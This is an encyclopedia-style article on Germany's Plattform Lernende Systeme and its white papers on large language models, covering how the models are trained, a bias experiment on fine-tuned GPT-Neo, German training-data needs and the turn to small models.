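# Plattform Lernende Systeme on generative AI and large language models

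## What the platform is and how it first responded to ChatGPT

Plattform Lernende Systeme (roughly, "learning systems platform") is a German network of about 200 experts on artificial intelligence. The federal research ministry founded it in 2017, and an office at acatech, the German Academy of Science and Engineering, runs it day to day from Munich and Berlin. Most members come from universities, research institutes and companies. They write papers for politicians, managers and the general public on what AI can do, where it goes wrong and how Germany should deal with it. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, much of that work has been about generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound, video or code, and the large language models behind it.

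### Organisation, members and money

According to *AI in Germany* (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2023), acatech and the High-Tech Forum, a body that advised the government on research policy, suggested founding the platform. The research minister and acatech's president have co-chaired its steering committee from the start. The current chairs are Dorothee Bär, minister since May 2025, and Claudia Eckert, a computer security researcher who took over from Jan Wörner on 1 July 2025 (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2025). Bär's ministry is now called Research, Technology and Space; older papers call it Education and Research.

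The ministry appoints the whole committee. Plattform Lernende Systeme's September 2025 progress report, *KI verantwortlich gestalten*, lists fourteen members, eight of whom work for companies, including Bosch, SAP, Infineon, Continental and the translation firm DeepL. The committee sets the themes, seven working groups write the papers, and the office edits and publishes them. Four of the groups cover topics that affect every use of AI (the technology itself, work, security together with law and ethics, and business models). The other three cover transport, health and robots.

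Company employees sit in the working groups too. In the technology group, which matters most for language models, eight of the 24 members work for companies, including SAP, BMW and Infineon. The group on work has three trade unionists and a representative of the employers' federation. Members of the working groups also include a data protection commissioner and people from the federal IT security office, a patients' association and the Catholic charity Caritas. The network is broad, but professors and people from industry far outnumber everyone else.

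Members volunteer their time, and both chairs thank them for it in the progress report. The platform's office had fourteen staff in 2025, but the report doesn't name a funder or give a budget. The ministry is the most likely funder, since it founded the platform and picks its leadership, but this is an inference.

The platform calls itself an "independent broker", but the phrase needs some qualification because the body as a whole works close to the government. The steering committee's meeting on 22 June 2026 dealt mainly with the government's AI roadmap, which aims to have AI generate ten per cent of German economic output by 2030. The account by Plattform Lernende Systeme (2026) records members' advice on carrying out the plan (more agile funding, attention to how the measures depend on each other) and no objection to the target. Individual members do disagree with ministers and with one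 another, as they did in 2023.

The platform remains active. Two new papers appeared in autumn 2026, and on 30 November the German science news service idw (2026) posted two video interviews with platform members, one on language models in robotics and one on AI skills.

### What kind of evidence the papers offer

A platform paper is the joint judgement of appointed experts, who draw on published research, interviews and workshops and have run almost no experiments of their own. The white paper on generative AI in companies by Houdeau, Peissner and colleagues (2026), *Generative KI verantwortungsvoll einsetzen*, is typical. Its main tool is the SWOT analysis, a table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Houdeau and colleagues aim to combine the entries into strategies, such as a way to counter a risk when a firm introduces the technology. This is a sensible way to organise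 what people already know, but it cannot show whether a strategy works.

According to the platform's member list from the year before, at least seven of the paper's eighteen authors worked for companies: two for Infineon and one each for IBM, Trumpf, Giesecke+Devrient, XITASO and incontext.technology. People in such jobs know what holds up a project in a factory or office, which few academics do. Some of them also work for firms that sell AI products or services, which is a reason to be cautious about their optimism about the market.

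The platform's papers usually take their numbers from other sources. In idw's *KI-Agenten in Unternehmen* (2026), a press release for a later white paper, the platform reports that 95 per cent of companies examined could not yet show a measurable return on AI. It attributes the figure to "a renowned study" but does not name the study there. The closest the platform has to its own data is an online map of AI in Germany, which listed 1,260 applications and 331 research institutions in September 2025, with a warning that the collection may be incomplete.

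### How a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. According to *Grundlagen der LLM* (Kohlrausch, 2026), a model has billions or trillions of parameters, and they contain its knowledge of language. The model on its own has no separate store of facts.

A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. From a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In *Generative KI in der Softwaretechnik*, Kosiol (2024) defines a language model as a mathematical function of this kind and notes that a token can also stand for a piece of sound, image or video. To generate text, the system picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

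Training sets the model's parameters. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of Bavaria is Munich". The model receives the first five words and assigns probabilities to possible sixth words. The training program then calculates a penalty, normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "Munich". The penalty is about 4.6 if that probability was 1% and about 0.7 if it was 50%. The program slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then continues with more text. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the text already contains the right answer. Kosiol gives this as a reason for training on next-word prediction, since any text can be used and the data are therefore comparatively cheap.

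After this stage, a model continues text well but is a poor assistant. It may answer a question with more questions, so developers train it further. Issa, Lorenz and Romeike (2025), who designed a teaching model for schools, divide the whole training process into three phases: learning to speak, learning to do things, and learning appropriate behaviour. The second phase is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of a particular task or field. A company can fine-tune an existing model on its own material at a small fraction of the cost of the original training.

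In the third phase, people commonly compare or score the model's answers. A second model (the reward model) learns to predict these ratings, and training then adjusts the language model's parameters to favour answers that the reward model scores highly. According to acatech's *Generative AI and ChatGPT* (2023), Volker Tresp, a professor of machine learning in Munich who co-leads the platform's technology group, singled out these additional stages as the difference between ChatGPT and its predecessors.

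A prompt, the user's instruction, changes the text from which the model continues but none of the model's parameters, so a correction typed into a chat has no lasting effect on the underlying model. *Zukunft gestalten! Mit generativer KI* (2025), a Plattform Lernende Systeme brochure for the general public, advises users to state the context, audience and desired format. This makes a difference because the model continues from that text.

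None of these steps checks whether an answer is true. The most likely continuation of a text can be fluent but false, and raters can only mark down the errors they notice. The result is hallucination, a false statement or invented source presented as fact. Heidelberg University's *Info page Large Language Models* lists further causes, such as ambiguous questions and training data that stop at a certain date.

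### January to March 2023

The steering committee discussed ChatGPT at its eleventh meeting, in late January 2023, about two months after the release. It was one item on a full agenda. Tresp summarised what the large models could do and suggested business uses such as customer service and technical support. In the discussion, according to acatech's *Steering Committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme* (2023), participants pointed to the need for a German language model, which the platform later set out in detail. Elsa Kirchner, who leads the robotics group, argued for hybrid AI, which combines learning from data with explicit rules and existing knowledge and so needs fewer resources.

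On 10 February the platform opened a web collection, "Perspectives on AI", with signed pieces by individual members. It is more revealing than most of the joint papers because the members did not have to agree on a text. Tresp was the most enthusiastic. acatech's *ChatGPT and language models* (2023) quotes him calling the technical successes "phenomenal" and a milestone on the way to true artificial intelligence, despite the wrong answers. He wanted European models, and he wanted people to check the output and make the final decision in sensitive areas.

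Johannes Hoffart, who heads the technical side of SAP's AI unit, considered office work. He was excited about connecting language models to databases and tables so that staff could work with business data more easily. SAP sells business software, so he was also describing the company's own line of products. His observation was still shrewd, because a model with access to the right records needs to rely less on what its parameters hold.

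Tresp and Hoffart were asking how to get more use out of the technology, but the communication scholar Christoph Neuberger thought that restraint came first. Writing about public debate, he warned of a "democracy simulation" in which machines take over the informing, discussing and deciding that citizens should do themselves. He called for moderation in using language models, in the media "and in other fields of application". The ethicist Peter Dabrock took a position between these two views. He expected the models both to distort social divisions and to expose them, and in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Perspectives on AI* he asked for criteria and public participation in working out what responsible use means.

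Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a law professor in Dresden, made the most specific prediction. She argued that an AI cannot be an author because it lacks creative ability. But if machines produce competent text and images in bulk, she said, courts may come to regard comparable human work as commonplace. They may then require more originality for copyright, so a writer could lose protection without any change in the statute.

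The collection has since grown to include a second interview with Tresp, which also appears in the 2025 progress report. He sounds more guarded than in 2023. He still says the models' performance surprises even specialists, but he leaves open whether they can form detailed mental models like the one a mechanic has of a car. He also asks whether it makes sense to talk about general artificial intelligence before anyone understands general intelligence in humans.

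The third event was a public evening at acatech on 14 March 2023. Jan Wörner, then the academy's president, opened it by describing his own experiments with ChatGPT. It had written a convincing description of acatech and a poem about the academy that amused the audience. When asked who the academy's president was, it gave an answer that acatech called "quite wrong".

The account does not record which name ChatGPT gave, so the cause of the error is unclear. ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, and Wörner must have taken office at about that time, since he finished a four-year term in mid-2025. The chatbot may have named a predecessor because its data were out of date, or it may have made up a plausible name. Both errors would look the same to the person asking, and the good description of acatech on the same screen made the wrong answer easier to believe. Tresp told the audience that the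 model always gives the most probable answer, even when it is incorrect. That is a fair summary for a lay audience, although chatbots generally pick at random among the likely tokens, which is why the same question can bring different replies.

Ute Schmid, a computer scientist from Bamberg and Tresp's co-leader in the technology group, saw little point in banning ChatGPT from schools. It bothered her that a chatbot's text, unlike a website, gives hardly any clue to its origin. She also feared that users would lose the ability to structure a complex problem for themselves. Hoffart expected the greatest upheaval in programming, where people would soon specify and test software and write hardly any original code. When members of the audience complained that the technology had reached the public before anyone assessed its effects, Schmid answered that human development had to remain the yardstick.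 Wörner would use ChatGPT for rough ideas and amusement but rely on verified sources for serious research.

### Main publications, 2023 to 2026

- **May 2023:** white paper on the foundations of large language models, their limits and the research they need (the research paper).
- **December 2023:** white paper on developing and using language models (the applications paper). acatech's *Generative AI* (2023) gives its main proposal as an open German data set that companies may use commercially.
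- **July 2024:** white paper on generative AI and democratic processes in a year of many elections.
- **June 2025:** white paper on explainable AI, asking who needs what explained and for what purpose.
- **2025:** *Zukunft gestalten! Mit generativer KI*, the brochure for the general public (the 2025 brochure).
- **September 2025:** short explainer on artificial general intelligence, "between promises and reality".
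- **By May 2026:** *Generative KI verantwortungsvoll einsetzen* (the company paper). Cyberagentur's *PLS White Paper* (2026), a notice from a federal cybersecurity agency, announced it on 26 May.
- **September 2026:** white paper on generative AI and AI agents in companies, covering systems that plan and carry out several steps of work with some autonomy.
- **October 2026:** discussion paper on using large AI models to help different makes of robot work together, which idw's *Neue Wege zur Interoperabilität von Robotern* (2026) summarises.

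## The May 2023 paper on what language models can and cannot do

Six months after the release of ChatGPT, the platform published its first white paper on large language models. *Große Sprachmodelle* explains how the models work, why they make mistakes and what German researchers should do about it. Tresp and Alexander Löser, a data scientist at the Berliner Hochschule für Technik, wrote it with four co-authors, including Johannes Hoffart of SAP and Katharina Morik, a computer scientist in Dortmund. They also interviewed two outsiders: Hinrich Schütze, a computational linguist in Munich, and Timo Möller, a co-founder of the software company deepset.

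### From similar words to missing logic

Löser and Tresp start from the distributional hypothesis, an old assumption in linguistics that words occurring in the same contexts have similar meanings. "Doctor" and "physician", for example, both appear near "patient" and "clinic". A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that work like coordinates. Training shifts the coordinates until words with similar uses lie close together.

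Löser and Tresp give no formula for closeness, but a common one is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*, which is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). Suppose "doctor" is (3, 1), "physician" is (2, 1) and "gravel" is (−1, 3). The cosine for "doctor" and "physician" is 7 divided by about 7.07, or 0.99. For "doctor" and "gravel" it is 0. Real models use hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

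The vectors then pass through the layers of a transformer, a network design that researchers introduced for machine translation in 2017. The model calculates how strongly each pair of words in a passage is related and gives stronger links more weight. The lower layers put word parts together and identify, for example, "Berliner Hochschule für Technik" as one name. Higher layers connect the name with its abbreviation, BHT, and layers above those can link words several sentences apart.

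The training text contains a great deal of logic because people put it into what they write. Schütze thinks the model only maps this logic as similarity rather than learning it, and picks up shortcuts in place of facts. Löser and Tresp conclude that the models are poor at logical inference and mathematics. They explain hallucination in a similar way, saying that the model makes connections where there are none. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes invents references. A model also cannot judge whether it is stating solid knowledge or guessing.

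A system built on vectors can do more than compare them, because each layer also transforms them. A series of transformations can carry out a rule, such as adding two digits, just as a pocket calculator adds using voltages. The paper's own account of the layers already goes beyond similarity, since an abbreviation need not resemble the name it stands for. The argument still has some intuitive force, because "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" are very similar sentences with opposite meanings.

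Much of the paper's list of unsolved problems comes from *Some remarks on Large Language Models*, an essay by the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023). Löser and Tresp took the item on bad arithmetic from the essay but left out Goldberg's more mundane explanation. He points out that the models read text in word pieces, which do not match the digits of a number neatly, and that they have no good means of learning relations such as "greater than". Developers can change how a model reads numbers, whereas if similarity were the cause, the problem would lie in the whole approach.

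### The octopus test

Löser and Tresp also argue that a model trained only on text learns how words relate to each other but not what they stand for in the world. Researchers call the connection between words and the world "grounding", and the paper illustrates its absence with a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020.

Alice and Bert are shipwrecked on separate islands and can only exchange text messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It eventually learns the statistical patterns well enough to predict Bert's replies, so it cuts the cable and answers Alice in his place. It handles small talk well, but then a bear chases Alice, and she asks how to defend herself with two sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, only the words, so it cannot help, and Alice realizes that she isn't talking to Bert.

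The octopus fails because Bender and Koller assume it would, so the story clarifies an idea but is not evidence about any real system. The octopus also has very little to read. A language model has been trained on a vast number of texts about bears, including advice on surviving them, and can pass some of it on, so Alice would get a usable answer from a current chatbot. This leaves open whether the chatbot understands what a bear is, which was Bender and Koller's question.

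Goldberg accepted that a model trained on text alone has no grounding, but denied that ChatGPT was such a model. Its developers had added specially written examples in which an instruction such as "please summarize this text" is followed by a text and its summary, so the word "summarize" appears together with an actual summary. They had also added program code with comments, which pairs descriptions in ordinary language with programs that do what is described. Goldberg called his own explanation hand-waving, but it weakens the comparison with the octopus. Löser and Tresp cite the essay for its list of limits and do not discuss this argument.

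Löser and Tresp set a higher standard for grounding. Someone who is told that the bus is coming can also see it, hear its engine, check the timetable and watch the other passengers move towards the kerb. They think a model needs this kind of perception and action. They mention an early experiment in which a language model sent commands to a software agent in a virtual world, while a second program reported back what had happened. They suggest that such a set-up might lead to a model that passes the octopus test.

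### Where the contributors disagree

Schütze was sceptical about making models bigger. "In my view we have reached a limit," he told the authors, because he could not see how anyone would solve hallucination and the lack of logic and explainability. Kristian Kersting, a Darmstadt professor and member of the technology group, thought that models larger than ChatGPT could have surprising additional abilities. Möller was the most confident, and in a July 2022 quotation he reduced the trend to "double the size = double the performance", without saying how he measured performance. Löser and Tresp present all three views without choosing between them.

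Schütze and Kersting could both be right, since a model can gain new abilities and keep its old faults. Later progress does not settle the argument about size, because developers have also changed how they train models and given them tools such as web search.

The paper contradicts itself more plainly on what a model does with its training text. According to Löser and Tresp, only word sequences that occur in the training data can play a role in what the model later generates. In an interview on the same page, Schütze says the trouble with large models is precisely that they do not memorise. He says they generalise, though only on the basis of similarity. Schütze is right, as the paper's own example shows, because when ChatGPT invents a reference, it produces a title that was in no training text. Löser and Tresp's claim is defensible only in a weaker form, that a model learns nothing about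 subjects its training data do not cover.

The paper recommends research on multilingual models as well as German ones, because a multilingual model can fill gaps in one language with knowledge from another. Schütze, one of the contributors, favoured a model trained only on German. German's many word endings and compounds make it harder for a transformer than English, but he thought a German model would be worth the effort because he expected multilingual models to bring many extra problems.

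### The bias experiment

Löser and Tresp show how researchers can detect prejudice in a model by describing an experiment from a bachelor's thesis that Morik supervised in Dortmund. Wald (2022) fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, separately on six collections of online posts and replies. Four came from Reddit: the share-trading forum WallStreetBets, several cryptocurrency forums, a general collection of comments on Covid-19, and NoNewNormal, a now-defunct forum against pandemic measures. The other two came from a Christian forum, ChristianChat, and a Muslim one, Ummah. Each collection supplied 1.5 to 2.8 million training examples.

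Wald then gave all seven models, including the original model, neutral prompts such as "What is your opinion on ...?", completed with words for fifteen social groups. Each model answered each of the 266 prompts 50 times, producing 13,300 texts. A program called VADER scored the sentiment of each text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and Wald averaged the scores for each group. Bias here means a gap between the averages for comparable groups within one model. ChristianChat, for instance, averaged 0.316 for Christians and 0.080 for Muslims, while Ummah's averages for Christians, Jews and Muslims were about equal.

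In the platform's summary of these results, Löser and Tresp wrongly report that the WallStreetBets model was negative towards all groups. It was the most abusive of the seven, but its average for Jewish people was positive, at 0.078, and its average for rich people was higher still. They also assume that the original GPT-Neo had relatively little bias because its training data included academic texts. Wald had measured this and found that GPT-Neo had the widest gap between rich and poor of any model, 0.427 against 0.007.

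That gap is hard to interpret, as Wald acknowledges. VADER counts "poor" as a negative word and "rich" as a positive one, and replies often repeat the word in the prompt. One model wrote that poor people "were the real victims of COVID-19, not the rich", which expresses sympathy but can still score as negative. VADER does not detect flattering stereotypes at all. Wald read all 50 replies the cryptocurrency model gave to a question about girls. About a third were about girls' looks or bodies, although this model had one of the highest sentiment scores for women.

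The experiment can show that the same model takes on a different tone towards social groups after training on different forums, but not what a forum's members believe or how much of the bias came from them rather than from GPT-Neo. Wald also fine-tuned only one model per forum, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Löser and Tresp go further and say that developers can use the method to find bias before a chatbot goes into service and then remove it, though Wald did not try to remove any. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023), a research article based on the thesis, came out in June, after the platform's paper.

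### What the authors wanted Germany to do

They first propose research on cheap ways to adapt models. In acatech's *AI language models made in Europe* (2023), Löser explains that for many German companies, building their own language model is not economical. They need an existing model that they can adapt to their field with little data. One method is to insert small modules, called adapters, between the model's layers and train only those, leaving the billions of other parameters unchanged. Another is few-shot learning, which uses only a handful of examples. Löser and Tresp also want standard tools for collecting, filtering, cleaning and labelling data, since these steps account for much of the cost.

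The second proposal is German training data that anyone may use, from legal documents to everyday conversation. The platform's December 2023 paper develops this proposal in detail.

Third, they call for tests of performance, robustness, bias and resource use, along with ways to recognise machine-written output automatically. There were few such tests for German at the time, and none for many important fields, such as law, health care and mechanical engineering. Löser and Tresp write in *Large Language Models*, the English summary, that a systematic collection of tests "can serve as a basis for certifying large language models". This is sensible, but a certificate also needs a pass mark, and they do not discuss who would set it. Setting one for bias would be awkward because, as Wald's thesis shows, the result depends on the word list and the scoring program.

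Finally, Löser and Tresp want a European network for building and studying large models. It would begin with existing research centres, bring in experts on hardware and neuroscience as well as AI, and contribute to regulation and technical standards. They regard German research as a good starting point, though the figure they cite is modest. Researchers from Germany contributed to 3.12 per cent of the large language and multimodal models in the AI Index for 2022, which put the country sixth. They do not say what the network would cost or when it should be set up.

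### The limits three years later

Others shared the paper's view of mathematics in 2023. *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society, stated that as of May 2023 no AI could reliably solve elementary word problems. That limit no longer holds. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI (November 2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

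This also counts against the argument from similarity. Language models still turn tokens into vectors, so if vectors ruled out logic and mathematics, Claude could not have contributed to a long and correct proof. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof that somebody or something has already found, so it could not have supplied all the logic. The combination of a learned model and explicit rules does resemble the hybrid AI that Löser and Tresp recommended.

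Hallucination has become less of a problem but has not gone away. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, launched a test of difficult factual questions, scored from −100 to 100 on its *AA-Omniscience Index*. Correct answers raise the score, wrong ones lower it, and declining to answer carries no penalty, so a model scores better by declining than by answering wrongly. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, and at launch the best model scored only slightly above 0. In a 2026 ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

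Most of the remaining trouble seems to be that models fail to recognise when they don't know something. Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers, at 68 per cent. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 22 per cent wrong and left about 10 per cent without a full answer, which means it gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time when it did not know.

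However, models can learn to decline questions. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 per cent. A model that size holds few facts, so it probably declined nearly every question. Löser and Tresp's statement that ChatGPT always provides an answer no longer describes language models in general. Goldberg had already noticed in January 2023 that human feedback had made ChatGPT somewhat cautious, but only until it began to write at length.

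The limit on text length has largely disappeared. In 2023 many models could handle only a few hundred or a few thousand words at once, and the paper cites GPT-4's 32,000 tokens as a sign that this was changing. A year later Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million tokens.

The weak sense of time is a harder case. Goldberg gave the example of a model trained on separate texts that name Obama, Trump and Biden as the current president, with no way to put these statements in chronological order. Web search gets round this by supplying a recent, dated page, but does not change what the model learned in training. Schütze rightly expected memory and retrieval, the ability to look up stored information, to play a large part in later developments.

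Rare events are less clear, and Goldberg himself was unsure about them. The 68 per cent on hard factual questions suggests that models now recall many obscure facts but still miss many others. Goldberg also feared that even German had too little text for models to match their results in English, whereas Löser and Tresp thought it had enough. In a later introduction to an article by Tresp, Plattform Lernende Systeme still names the need for large amounts of data as a limit of generative AI, along with a lack of transparency.

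Transparency, or explainability, is the limit with the least measurable progress. It has no widely accepted score, partly because a doctor, a developer and a customer need different explanations. Löser and Tresp saw promise in letting users ask a chatbot follow-up questions. But the chatbot's explanation of its reasoning is also generated text, and may not match the calculation that produced the answer. This matters less in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof however the model arrived at it, than in medicine, where a doctor has no such checker for a suggested diagnosis.

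## The December 2023 paper on reducing dependence on foreign models

The platform's second white paper on language models, *Große Sprachmodelle entwickeln und anwenden* by Löser and Tresp, came out in December 2023 and deals with the companies that want to use these models. It starts by noting that most leading models came from the United States and China. A German company that used one had to rely on training data it could not inspect and on a supplier it could hardly influence. Löser and Tresp want more digital sovereignty, which they define as the ability of people, companies and governments to decide freely how to shape digital change. This requires a real choice of technology, but not that every part be European, although some of their proposals favour European technology.

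### Six layers of dependence

They divide the problem into six layers, loosely following an earlier acatech scheme to which they added skilled people.

| Layer | What Germany and the EU had in 2023 | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Law and values | A draft AI Act | Well-known models that met its planned requirements |
| Data | Several large collections of German text | A large collection that companies could legally use |
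| Chips | ASML's machines, which chipmakers depend on | Leading AI chips (the EU had 10% of the chip market) |
| Computing centres | 36 of the world's 500 fastest computers in Germany alone | Enough commercial centres (74% of companies used outside providers for at least part of their core applications) |
| Access to models | Open models and a few start-ups | Developers as large as the American and Chinese ones |
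| Skilled people | Third place in an international ranking of AI talent | Language-model specialists (an estimated 60 to 80 new PhDs a year in Germany) |

Europe can gain computing power and still depend on foreign chips. Löser and Tresp expected JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, to start operating at the end of 2024. It opened in September 2025 and gives European researchers a very large machine of their own, but it runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. Löser and Tresp also listed Intel's planned factory in Magdeburg among their examples of new chip factories, but Intel cancelled it in July 2025.

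### Train, rent or adapt

Löser and Tresp compare three ways for a company to get a language model. Training its own model gives the company the most control, but few companies have the money and the staff. Renting one, by sending requests over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI, is easy to start. But the company's data leave the company, the fees may make some ideas unprofitable, and German customers may be the last to get new functions. The third way is to download an open model, adapt it and run it behind the company's own firewall.

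The paper describes the third route as realistic for contracts, medical records and program code, which few companies would hand to an outsider. For harmless data, many firms will probably keep renting, according to the paper. It also warns that when a large foreign company releases an open model, outside developers improve it for free, and the company can build their ideas into its closed products.

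An open model also solves only part of the legal problem. A company could download Llama 2 and run it in Germany to keep its own data in the country, but Meta, the model's developer, could not guarantee that the training data were free of copyrighted works and personal information.

Johannes Otterbach, one of the experts Löser and Tresp interviewed, argued in 2022 for adapting existing models, because training from scratch was expensive and free models were available in many languages. By the time the paper appeared, he had moved to nyonic, a German start-up that planned to build its own models. The paper lists nyonic among the European alternatives.

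### An invoice and a patient

The business example is document processing. Software has to turn a PDF or paper invoice into text, find the supplier, amounts and reference numbers, and match the supplier to the company's records. SAP's Chargrid model treats the page as a grid with each character in its original position, so a network designed for images can use the layout as well as the words. A later version, BERTgrid, replaces the characters with vectors that also reflect the surrounding words, produced by the language model BERT. BERT is an open model from Google and tiny by today's standards, so SAP was already adapting American technology and did not need a large German model for this product.

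In the medical example, a doctor enters a short, often incomplete description of a patient. The system suggests diagnoses and highlights the words that counted most towards each one. It calculates a typical pattern for every diagnosis from earlier cases and compares the new description with these patterns. A doctor in an emergency department can quickly check the highlighted words, though they show only what influenced the suggestion, not whether it is right.

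Two of the paper's five authors worked for SAP and two for the Berliner Hochschule für Technik, where the medical prototype comes from. Only Tresp worked for neither. The other four know the systems firsthand, and the paper lists the authors' employers on its closing pages. But it gives no accuracy figures for either system and compares neither with a competitor's, so readers learn what the software does but not how well it works.

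The case for German data is stronger in medicine than in invoice processing. Most medical language models learn from English texts because the large public collections are in English. Löser and Tresp cite research finding that translation can transfer the knowledge, but only if it is good enough for medical language.

### How much German text is enough?

Löser and Tresp's main proposal is a large, carefully selected collection of German text that anyone may use, including commercially. They point to Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, of which only 0.17 per cent, or about 3.4 billion, were German. They think a few hundred billion German tokens, roughly a hundred times as many, may be enough for a multilingual model.

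The paper's conversion of 300 to 500 billion tokens into 10 to 15 terabytes of text is wrong, as its own table of data sets shows. In that table, CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web text, takes up 27 terabytes, and its 357 billion German tokens are 5.66 per cent of the total. The whole collection therefore has about 6.3 trillion tokens, at an average of 4.3 bytes each. If German is close to that average, 300 billion tokens need about 1.3 terabytes and 500 billion about 2.2. Ten to 15 terabytes would hold between 2.3 and 3.5 trillion tokens. For the paper's figures to match, a token would have to be 20 to 50 bytes long, which is longer than most German words.

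In acatech's press release, Löser raised the figure to 20 terabytes, or ten laptop hard disks. The authors may have been thinking of raw web text, which shrinks a great deal when developers remove duplicates and rubbish, but they do not say so.

The mistake makes the project look several times larger than it is. The target is a few hundred billion tokens, and CulturaX alone already had enough German text to meet it in 2023, but without permission to use that text. CulturaX comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that includes copyrighted material. Such collections rely on the American doctrine of fair use, as Löser and Tresp note, and a European company can't count on that doctrine.

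The German Reference Corpus in Mannheim shows how slow it can be to collect text lawfully. It holds 55 billion words, and by 2017 its managers had signed licence agreements with more than 200 rights holders. Even so, only researchers may use it, for non-commercial purposes, and they cannot get a copy of the whole collection.

Other researchers have since built much of what Löser and Tresp asked for. *The German Commons* (2025), by Gienapp, Schröder, Schweter and colleagues, presented 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. That is about half of the December 2023 paper's target, if "a few hundred billion" means 300 billion. Much of the text comes from old newspapers and books, which are out of copyright but less useful for training a model to write modern business letters.

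Löser and Tresp also estimated that training a German model on the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, would cost 15 to 20 million euros. Computing would account for only 2 to 3 million of that. Most of the rest would presumably go on salaries, since they allowed for 60 to 80 person-years of work. The computing would take three to four months on 1,000 graphics chips.

### The policy options and what became of them

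The closing chapter starts with the data set, which project staff would assemble with help from data engineers and licensing lawyers. Löser and Tresp then call for AI chips developed in Europe, computing centres that grow with demand, and both open and commercial models that follow European law. They also want closer ties between language researchers and machine-learning researchers, who still too often work separately, and between companies and universities.

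The paper's ideas on training people are its most practical. Doctoral students could spend part of their fourth or fifth year in a company, writing software good enough for real products while still working on publications. For experts from other fields, the paper recommends copying a programme at the Charité hospital in Berlin that relieves young doctors of some clinical duties so that they can help develop AI for everyday hospital work.

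None of the options has a deadline or a responsible body, and the only detail on funding for an open model is that it could be public or private. The paper ends with two open questions about generative AI's effects on society and how to respond to them, which the platform took up in later publications. It would have been more relevant here to ask whether a German model could keep up with foreign ones, and who would use it if it could not.

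Löser and Tresp named Aleph Alpha, Mistral, nyonic and Silo AI as possible alternatives to foreign suppliers. Within a year, the American chipmaker AMD had bought Silo AI, a Finnish company. In 2024 Aleph Alpha, the best-known German contender, shifted its focus from competing with its own large models to software that helps companies and public authorities use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough to sustain a business. France's Mistral has continued to develop models.

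OpenGPT-X, another of the paper's examples, was a public project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with funding from the economics ministry. It produced the model Teuken 7B, which became a prominent example in the platform's next paper on the subject.

### The turn to small models

By 2026 Plattform Lernende Systeme had shifted its emphasis from building a large German model to using small ones. In its company paper, Houdeau and colleagues recommend small language models, usually with up to ten billion parameters, to firms with sensitive data and limited budgets. These models can run on existing equipment, cost less and let the firm control its data and updates.

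The arithmetic supports the paper's claim about equipment. A parameter normally takes up two bytes, so a model with seven billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single good graphics card. Developers can compress the parameters to half a byte each, which reduces the requirement to 3.5 gigabytes. An uncompressed model with a trillion parameters needs about 2,000 gigabytes, and therefore a rack of specialised machines.

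Teuken 7B has about seven billion parameters. The OpenGPT-X team trained it from scratch in all 24 official EU languages, and about half of the training data were not in English. The team also built its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer designed mainly for English tends to split German words into more tokens, which increases computing time. Companies may download Teuken, change it and build it into their own products.

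Teuken's training also shows how much training practice has changed since 2023. Löser and Tresp reported that developers were using up to 50 or 100 tokens per parameter. The version of Teuken that Houdeau and colleagues describe was trained on 6 trillion tokens, or more than 800 per parameter. Using more tokens per parameter has improved small models a lot, but it makes the supply of good text in each language more important.

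The company paper is less careful about which models a firm can run itself. Right after stating that small models can run locally, it lists OpenAI's GPT-4o mini among the leading ones, although OpenAI has never published that model's size. OpenAI has also never released its weights (the trained parameters), so a company can only use it through servers that OpenAI or a partner runs, which makes it unsuitable for a firm that wants to keep patient data in the building. A footnote recommends the program Ollama for training small models, but Ollama is for running models that are already trained.

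The paper's comparison table has a similar problem, because it lists large models as needing an internet connection and small ones as not needing one. Whether data stay in the building depends on who operates the machine the model runs on. A hospital group with enough hardware can run a large open model in its own computing centre, and many small models are available only online.

Houdeau and colleagues report no test in which a small model did a company's work as well as a large one. Their table draws on a research survey and on web pages from IBM and the software firm Ataccama. IBM sells small models and employs one of the paper's authors. The advice is still reasonable for narrow, repetitive tasks such as sorting documents, where a firm can measure the error rate on its own files before adopting a small model.

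### What the platform says about the AI Act

In 2023 Löser and Tresp hoped the AI Act would make both foreign and European developers respect European values. Plattform Lernende Systeme explained the finished law in *AI Act of the European Union* (2024). The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as software that evaluates job applications. Developers of general-purpose models have to document their training and comply with copyright law, and they have extra duties if a model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train.

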